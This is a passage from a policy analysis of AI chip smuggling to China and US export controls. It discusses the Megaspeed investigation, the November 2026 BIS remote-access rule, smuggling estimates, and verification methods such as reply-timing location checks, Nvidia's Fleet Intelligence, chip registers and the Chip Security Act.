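Checks at the time of sale cannot reveal a resale that the buyer has not yet arranged. Hidden ownership already exists at that point, but the seller may not be able to find it. The licence requirement covers any company with an ultimate parent in China, so the seller has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent.

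The AI Diffusion Rule included a licence requirement for advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries such as China. For about a year after BIS dropped the rule, sellers weren't sure whether the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) treats the guidance as a sign that American firms had been selling to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Orders from Southeast Asia had surged in the meantime, but FDD concedes that the number of chips involved is unclear. The guidance let companies keep using chips they had already bought without a licence.

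Renting was even harder for a seller to detect. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy chips, keep them in place and rent them all to a Chinese company, and an inspector with a complete list of serial numbers would have found nothing wrong.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, illustrates several of these problems. It reportedly imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The US Commerce and Justice departments rarely discuss open investigations, but they issued a joint statement about this one on 16 November 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises the statement.

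The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The US government added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in November 2026. Neither department has announced charges, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

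Nvidia thus decided to stop selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government restricted the company. During that time, a supplier that checked Megaspeed's name against the official lists would have found nothing, and Epoch AI notes reports that Megaspeed had a supplier besides Nvidia. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on the company despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk. Investigators sometimes have reason to delay a public listing, because it warns the target. But BIS agents had visited the office by June 2025, so Megaspeed knew they were interested.

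Late in 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed's chips at the government's request and could not account for about 50,000 of them. That is more than the total number of H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China under American licences, about 40,000. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more Megaspeed warehouses, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the warehouses.

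If the later count is right, Megaspeed may not have smuggled anything. But a company that rents out computing earns nothing from chips in a warehouse, so investigators would still want to know why the chips were there and for how long. An independent count would also be more persuasive than Nvidia's own, because Nvidia is the seller and is investigating national security concerns that arose from Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Those concerns don't show that anyone relaxed a check.

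Megaspeed's chip rentals are better documented than the alleged smuggling. The company put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Lawyers generally considered this legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company, but Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China.

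Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Megaspeed's chips never entered Singapore and went through it only on paper, according to The Korea Times, so Singapore's customs service had nothing to inspect.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS responded to this kind of renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) describes the rule as the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and says it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls.

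To limit diversion, BIS now requires sellers to get a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS will decide each application individually and consider how well the country controls its exports and cooperates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports that list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination and the number of chips.

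For these five countries, BIS will now see most orders before they ship, which it could not do when Megaspeed was buying. Applicants can still lie, but an official can compare their claims with other applications, and a false statement on a licence form is easier to prosecute than a vague assurance to a salesman. Smugglers may also choose other countries. In the Keelung case in Taiwan, the defendants allegedly declared that the servers were going to Japan, which is not one of the five, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. BIS can add countries to the list.

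The other part applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), which is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations times the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million, added up across all the chips that these customers can use:

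12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 (the TPP of one H100) = 757.96

The licence requirement begins at 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, which would draw about one megawatt, and at 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which should make it harder for a large customer to stay under the limit.

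To show that it did not know about a forbidden use, a seller must now obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls the companies that rent from it. If the data centre can't or won't provide this, BIS will presume that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale. Previously, a seller that never learned of a red flag had no duty to look for one.

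The rule also applies after delivery, so an operator that starts renting to a restricted customer above the limit needs BIS's permission even if it bought the chips lawfully for another purpose. Operators already doing so when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

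Several kinds of renting remain possible. Chinese companies can still use chips in American data centres, because those chips were never exported. BIS could visit such a site without asking a foreign government. Computing that customers use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest videos or products, is also exempt if the operator files a report. BIS would have difficulty checking this, since the same chips can do exempt and non-exempt work, and an inspector who counts servers can't see what they are computing.

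The legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had advised that a company selling only computing capacity is not exporting anything and so falls outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. It now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered some of this renting. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals "significant but contestable".

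Companies have reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. Each sale within the five countries may need a licence, and each leaves more chips with owners who never dealt with Nvidia.

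### How many chips have been smuggled

Published estimates differ in what they count and which years they cover. Some are in H100-equivalents (H100e), which are not a count of chips.

| Estimate | Period covered | Method | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | Extrapolates from known cases, using the number of Chinese sellers and what each sells | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
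| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Through 2025 | Projects the CNAS figure forward | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | Scales up alleged diversions and combines the result with a count of sellers | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Institute for Progress, reported July 2026 | 2026 | Assumes that 4% of planned American output is smuggled | 276,000 chips | None |
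| Nanos and colleagues, December 2026 | To late 2026 | Compares chip shipments with known data centres outside China, and uses trade statistics | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None |

The first three estimates are close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's count of sellers also draws on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three would be wrong in the same direction. Epoch gives more weight to its estimate from alleged diversions, which depends less on that assumption. The Institute for Progress figure is an assumption about the future, not a measurement.

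The estimate from Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis is harder to compare because it is in units of power. Tom's Hardware calculates that 1.5 gigawatts would run about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million of the newer B200s, counting only the chips' power use. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, the same power would run about 1.2 million H100s. All of these counts are well above Epoch's central figure, perhaps partly because the newer estimate includes most of 2026.

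Nanos and colleagues publish some of their evidence. China records 75 times more imports of servers from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China, because China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it sent them. The records also include ordinary servers, but the average price of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI machines. Using similar data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds a pattern consistent with $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. The price comparison is good evidence that AI servers take this route but weaker evidence of the total, and SemiAnalysis sells much of its underlying data only to subscribers.

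Under Epoch's central estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, with a median of 10%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total AI computing power, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100e. A separate calculation, based on what Chinese AI models would need, gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident only that its answer is within an order of magnitude.

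Nvidia has disputed much of this. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted to China. Hsu's guilty plea that October and Sun's a year later showed that some had been, though they give little indication of how many. Nvidia also argues that Chinese buyers don't need to smuggle chips because Huawei's are improving. But black-market prices were rising in 2026, and Expansión reports that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Demand for smuggled chips may fall as Huawei's improve, but there was little sign of that by mid-2026.

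Nvidia has a stronger argument when it says that sales figures can mislead, since its revenue from Singapore reflected billing addresses. No government has accused it of helping smugglers. Its objections are strongest against treating a large order or an odd trade figure as proof, and weaker against the argument that smuggling is extensive.

### How the cases came to light

The joint statement counts 17 defendants in six American investigations into chip smuggling. Court papers usually describe the alleged crime in more detail than the clue that prompted the investigation, so it is often unclear how an investigation began. The table covers five American cases, one in Singapore and one in Taiwan.

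| Case | First known lead | What inspection contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas) | A shipment stopped in Atlanta for reasons not made public, then a tip about a New Jersey warehouse | Agents stopped the Atlanta shipment and seized the relabelled goods |
| Super Micro | Unclear, though the company's staff and BIS both put shipments on hold | A BIS officer visited the buyer after the servers had allegedly gone |
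| Janford | Unclear | Law enforcement disrupted two of the four alleged exports |
| Thai company | Unclear, though Nvidia says its screening turned the buyers away | None reported |
| Lui | Unclear; the reported evidence includes payments and shipping papers | None reported |
| Aperia (Singapore) | Anonymous tip | None reported |
| Keelung (Taiwan) | Unclear | Raids stopped about 50 servers from leaving |

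Investigators have acknowledged receiving a tip in two of the seven cases. Operation Gatekeeper is the only case with a known early stop of an outgoing shipment, and even there agents may have been acting on a tip or a suspicious record. So there is no clear example of a random or routine inspection uncovering a smuggling ring.

Inspection has been more useful for limiting the damage once investigators know where to look. American authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash in the wider Gatekeeper investigation, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Prosecutors in Taiwan raided nine sites in June 2026, according to Wondrasek's *Nvidia Chip Smuggling and the Taiwan-China Semiconductor Crackdown*. The group under investigation had allegedly arranged to export 130 servers, of which 74 reached China. Commerce had also been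 investigating Megaspeed for months before anyone visited its office.

The table probably understates what customs officers do, because it includes only cases with charges. An officer who finds undeclared servers may seize them without identifying the people behind the shipment. The table omits the 102 servers that Malaysian customs stopped in June and October 2026, which were worth more than $40 million if each cost as much as the October machines.

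## Remote checks on installed chips

End-use checks are rare partly because an officer has to travel to each one. An AI chip in use has power and usually a network connection, so unlike a crate of accelerometers, it can answer a message from another country. Location verification is a technical check that an installed chip is where its owner says it is. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that the most promising approach is to measure how long a chip takes to reply.

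### How a reply time limits the distance

The chip maker puts a different secret key in each chip. A landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier reply would fail the check.

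No signal can outrun light, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time / 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Sanya, the nearest large Chinese city, which is almost 2,000 km away. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, because radio signals travel almost that fast. The limit is then 1,500 km, which still rules out Sanya.

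Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables bend, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If a chip 50 km from the Singapore landmark took 60 milliseconds to reply, the check would show only that it was within 6,000 km, an area that includes nearly all of China. A slow reply therefore does not show that a chip is in China, although a fast one can show that it is elsewhere.

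Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within the distance limit for each one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that chips near a border need the most precision. To show that a chip in a data centre 100 km from the Chinese border is outside China, a landmark next to the data centre would need to receive a reply within one millisecond. Avellar and Grunewald suggest dense networks of landmarks near the places where diversion is most likely.

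A chip that replies from China may also be there legally. American chipmakers have won approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times. To interpret a reply, the checker needs a record of where that chip is supposed to be.

### Cost and the first versions

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The earlier IAPS report estimated less than $1 million to set up a scheme and maintain it for several years, presumably with far fewer landmarks.

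For a million chips, the higher estimate is $2.50 to $12.50 a chip each year. That is no cheaper than site inspections, which Aarne and Grunewald expect to cost about $2.50 a chip. But the number of landmarks depends mostly on geography, so checking ten million chips might cost only $0.25 to $1.25 each. Landmarks could also contact every connected chip daily, whereas an inspector would visit most sites once or twice a year at most. The owner would pay little beyond the staff time to install the software and keep the connection working.

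A rudimentary prototype of a remote check already works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has also built its own version, which estimates the country a chip is in from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report cited by TechInformed. Nvidia had shown it privately to customers before releasing it and planned to make it optional.

### Fleet Intelligence

This work led to Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. Nvidia described it as optional in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. The operator installs a small program on each server to send data about the chips' power use, temperature and faults to Nvidia's cloud. The service also checks, once a day or on request, that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its settings.

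The service is less clear about location. According to Nvidia's *Inventory*, a page of the user manual, the operator enrols each machine and names its zone, and a machine without a zone name appears as "Unassigned". The zone name is the operator's own claim, much like the destination on an export declaration. Timing checks could test that claim, but according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits.

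Older chips get weaker checks or none. Nvidia supports checks on three generations of chips, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but the daily identity check works only on the two newer ones. The 400 A100s in the Janford indictment are too old to enrol. The H100s and H200s in the same indictment could enrol but not prove their identity, while the B300s in the Taiwanese case could do both. The IAPS prototype works on H100s, so Nvidia could perhaps extend the identity check to Hopper.

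In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring computing providers in Southeast Asia to enrol in the service if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Outside that programme the service remained voluntary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States, and that it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

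The announcement gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that no penalty has been stated for companies that don't comply. Nvidia could refuse to sell those companies more chips, which would seriously threaten a business that rents chips out. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, called the new American rules "another hurdle" for honest buyers, but said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval.

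Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The new requirement will raise the number, but it leaves out universities, manufacturers and other buyers that run chips for their own use, and a smuggler's front company could claim to be one of these buyers.

### Registers, returned chips, video and trackers

Other checks can cover chips that timing cannot. The simplest is a register, which would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. BIS would run it, and owners would report every sale or move. In principle, it could list every chip that the makers sell. Filing a report would take an owner little effort, though a reseller with many small orders would have noticeably more paperwork. Because the register would rely on owners' reports, it would miss an unreported resale until somebody checked.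 It would also miss some chips already abroad unless their owners and governments cooperated.

A register lets BIS call in particular chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which BIS or an accredited auditor picks serial numbers at random and tells the owners to send those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline is so short that a chip almost certainly has to be in the country already to meet it. Trained staff confirm that it is the right chip and return it.

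Return requests work for chips that are old, switched off or in a warehouse, because nobody needs to contact them over a network. BIS could request any registered chip, but in practice it would examine very few. At one chip in 2,000 a year, the rate calculated for a population of a million chips, an owner with 10,000 chips would send in about five a year. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. That is nine in every 2,000, and return requests would add one more. The owner would lose the use of the chip for a few days, although BIS could lend a replacement, and removing it may interrupt the rest of the server.

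The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can identify chips, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They rate the method as highly effective, but no one has tried it in export control. An owner who misses a deadline because of a courier's mistake would at first look the same as one who sold the chip.

Video inspection costs less than a visit and covers more chips than a return request. One form uses fixed cameras in the data centre, which the owner would have to install and leave running. Nuclear inspectors already use sealed cameras to watch material between visits. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor gives instructions, such as which rack to open and which serial numbers to show. This takes some staff time but requires no equipment beyond the camera.

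BIS could run these sessions itself, or accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do. Aarne and Grunewald's plan needs about 70 inspections a month for a million chips. If each took one auditor a working day by video, four auditors could do them all. Avellar and Grunewald rate video below an in-person visit, partly because a remote auditor cannot touch the equipment. A walkthrough also covers only the building the owner shows, on that day.

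Most of the published diversions happened while chips were on their way to the data centre. A tracking device in the shipment can follow them during that stage, which these methods cannot. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they considered at high risk of diversion. Investigators choose the shipments and pay for the devices, so the method costs the owner nothing. It suits only a few suspicious orders, because hiding a device in every crate would take a lot of work and would not stay secret for long. A tracker shows where the crate went, usually for a limited time, but not what happens to the chips after someone unpacks them.

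| Method | Who would run it | Chips it could cover | Cost to the owner | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply timing | Chip makers, at BIS's request | Nearly all connected chips of recent models | Installing software | Chips in transit or storage, offline or never enrolled, and some older models |
| Register | BIS | All chips that makers or owners report | Filing reports | Unreported sales and moves |
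| Return requests | BIS or auditors, with embassies | Any registered chip, but few at a time | A chip out of use for days | Unregistered chips and most small diversions |
| Video inspection | BIS or auditors | All chips at the sites that auditors choose | Staff time, and cameras if fixed | Undeclared sites and later moves |
| Shipment trackers | Investigators | A few suspicious shipments | None | Unselected shipments, and chips after unpacking |

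Timing and the register depend on each other, because timing shows which chips are responding from an approved place and the register lists the chips that should have responded. Without a register, a chip that was never enrolled goes unnoticed because nobody expects a response from it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 but not yet law, would make some check of this kind compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) calls those charges the decisive trigger. House and Senate leaders have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for about half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, signed off on 3 December,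 according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Under the committee's text of the bill, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The department would choose the mechanism, and the options include inspections, company statements and location signals. Companies would also have to report unauthorised movements and changes of user. ZDNet Korea reports that the bill doesn't compel makers to add tracking or remote shut-off, and that existing security practices can count. These terms are looser than the tracking requirement that the bill's supporters sometimes describe. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

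The bill leaves the main decision to the agency that will write the rule. If the department accepted a company's own statement, the bill would add little to the end-use statements buyers already sign. BIS would learn far more than it does now if the department chose timing checks with a register. The bill also appears not to cover chips already abroad unless someone re-exports or transfers them.

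*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, criticises two details of the committee's text. The text mentions "periodic" audits, which could give a dishonest owner time to prepare, and a year is a long time to wait for a rule. The department could avoid both problems by making its audits random and finishing the rule early. According to Eastland's sources, the final text has changed only minimally.

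The industry's position has shifted. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account should be treated with some caution. But Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that the basic technology is infeasible. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg's reporters also saw the announcement as a change from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

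### Objections

Chip companies worry that a tracking function would give attackers a way in. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switches, backdoors or tracking hardware. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Tom's Hardware) quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

This objection is strongest against proposals that go beyond locating a chip. IAPS has discussed regulators one day being able to remotely lock chips in forbidden places, and others have suggested chips that restrict themselves. With either, an error or a successful attack could shut down a lawful data centre. A chip that only signs a number and sends it back would be much less useful to an attacker. Jacobs observes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence cannot switch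 a chip off. Anyone can read the source code of the program that customers install, but it could still contain a flaw, like any other program on a server.

The keys in the chips might also not stay secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

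Privacy is a stronger objection to Fleet Intelligence than to location checks in general. The service collects data on how hard each chip is working, which could reveal a lot about a company's business. A tool that only checked location would need little more than the signed reply. It would still reveal the chips' location to an American company or agency, but buyers of licensed chips have normally disclosed the address already.

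Companies also argue that customers who dislike monitoring will buy Chinese chips instead. Jensen Huang has said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", but he was talking about sales bans, which are a much larger burden than a free program on a server. Rudometkin's company is willing to adopt the program if that helps win approval for sales, and rising black-market prices in 2026 suggest that even buyers in China still badly want Nvidia's products. Foreign governments may be harder to satisfy than companies because they may dislike American checks inside their own data centres and can steer local buyers elsewhere. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness.

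Skilled smugglers can falsify both timing and video. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus calls the timing problem "solvable with authenticated network connectivity". AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that interference would often leave a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which would give regulators a reason to look closer. Avellar and Grunewald argue more modestly that a check is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive. This seems right, as long as BIS doesn't treat a passed check as proof and stop visiting.

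### The chips that do not answer

Suppose a register lists a million chips, and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them. Without remote checks, inspectors would need to check 2,995 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of picking at least one smuggled chip. Now suppose that landmarks contact every chip, and 980,000 respond from approved places. The other 20,000 don't respond, including all 1,000 smuggled ones. Smuggled chips make up 5% of this group, compared with 0.1% of the register, so inspectors who pick at random from it need only 59 checks for the same chance.

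Remote checks can therefore greatly reduce the problem of rare inspection, but officials still have to find out why the remaining chips do not respond. Most will have innocent explanations. Operators switch servers off to repair or move them, networks fail, and an outage at one large data centre could cut off thousands of chips overnight. Some secure sites have no outside connection. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, about 4,500 of the million chips would also fail permanently each year. Officials would need a way to remove these from the register, such as a record from the maker that the broken chips were returned.

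Waiting would remove many of the innocent cases. If 5,000 chips were still silent after a month, the smuggled ones would make up 20% of them, and 14 random checks would be enough for a 95% chance of finding one. Explaining all 5,000 would be much harder, since that is more than three times the number of end-use checks BIS makes in a year. Silent chips would often come in batches, though, so one explanation could cover a whole room of servers.

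The Megaspeed case shows how this might work. With compulsory enrolment and a register, investigators would have seen from the start that the 50,000 or so chips Nvidia could not at first account for were not reporting in, and could have asked about them months earlier. They would still have needed a physical inspection to learn whether the chips were in a warehouse or in China.

New chips need a deadline for their first reply, because a chip that goes missing in transit never comes online at its declared address. With a 60-day deadline, the servers that prosecutors say left for China in April and May 2025 would have become overdue by about the end of July, months before the Commerce Department's officer visited. The check would have come too late to save those servers, but it might have stopped later orders. It would also have been harder to pass with non-working replicas, which cannot sign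 anything.

All of this depends on nearly every chip being enrolled and on most smuggled chips failing to respond. If only neoclouds have to enrol, a smuggler can order through another kind of company. A chip that responds from an approved data centre in Malaysia may also be rented to a customer in China.

BIS could make enrolment a condition of the licences that most AI chip sales to the five listed countries now need. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing as the first alarm, video to corroborate it, and site visits for high-risk exports and unexplained results. A silent chip could then go through steps like these:

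1. The system asks the owner for an explanation within a few days and accepts a repair record or an outage notice that covers the whole site.
2. If the chip stays silent, the owner has to bring it online, or show it to an auditor by video if it is in storage.
3. BIS asks for a random few of the chips that are still unexplained to come to an embassy within 48 hours.
4. If the owner misses that deadline, BIS or an auditor visits, and the seller holds further orders until the visit is over.

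The hold on orders matters most because it limits the loss while officials investigate. BIS could not rely on its current follow-up to impose the hold, since it has been slow even to add names to its own watch list. Nvidia can act faster, as it did with Megaspeed. But a seller that halts orders loses revenue, so the licence would have to make the hold automatic.
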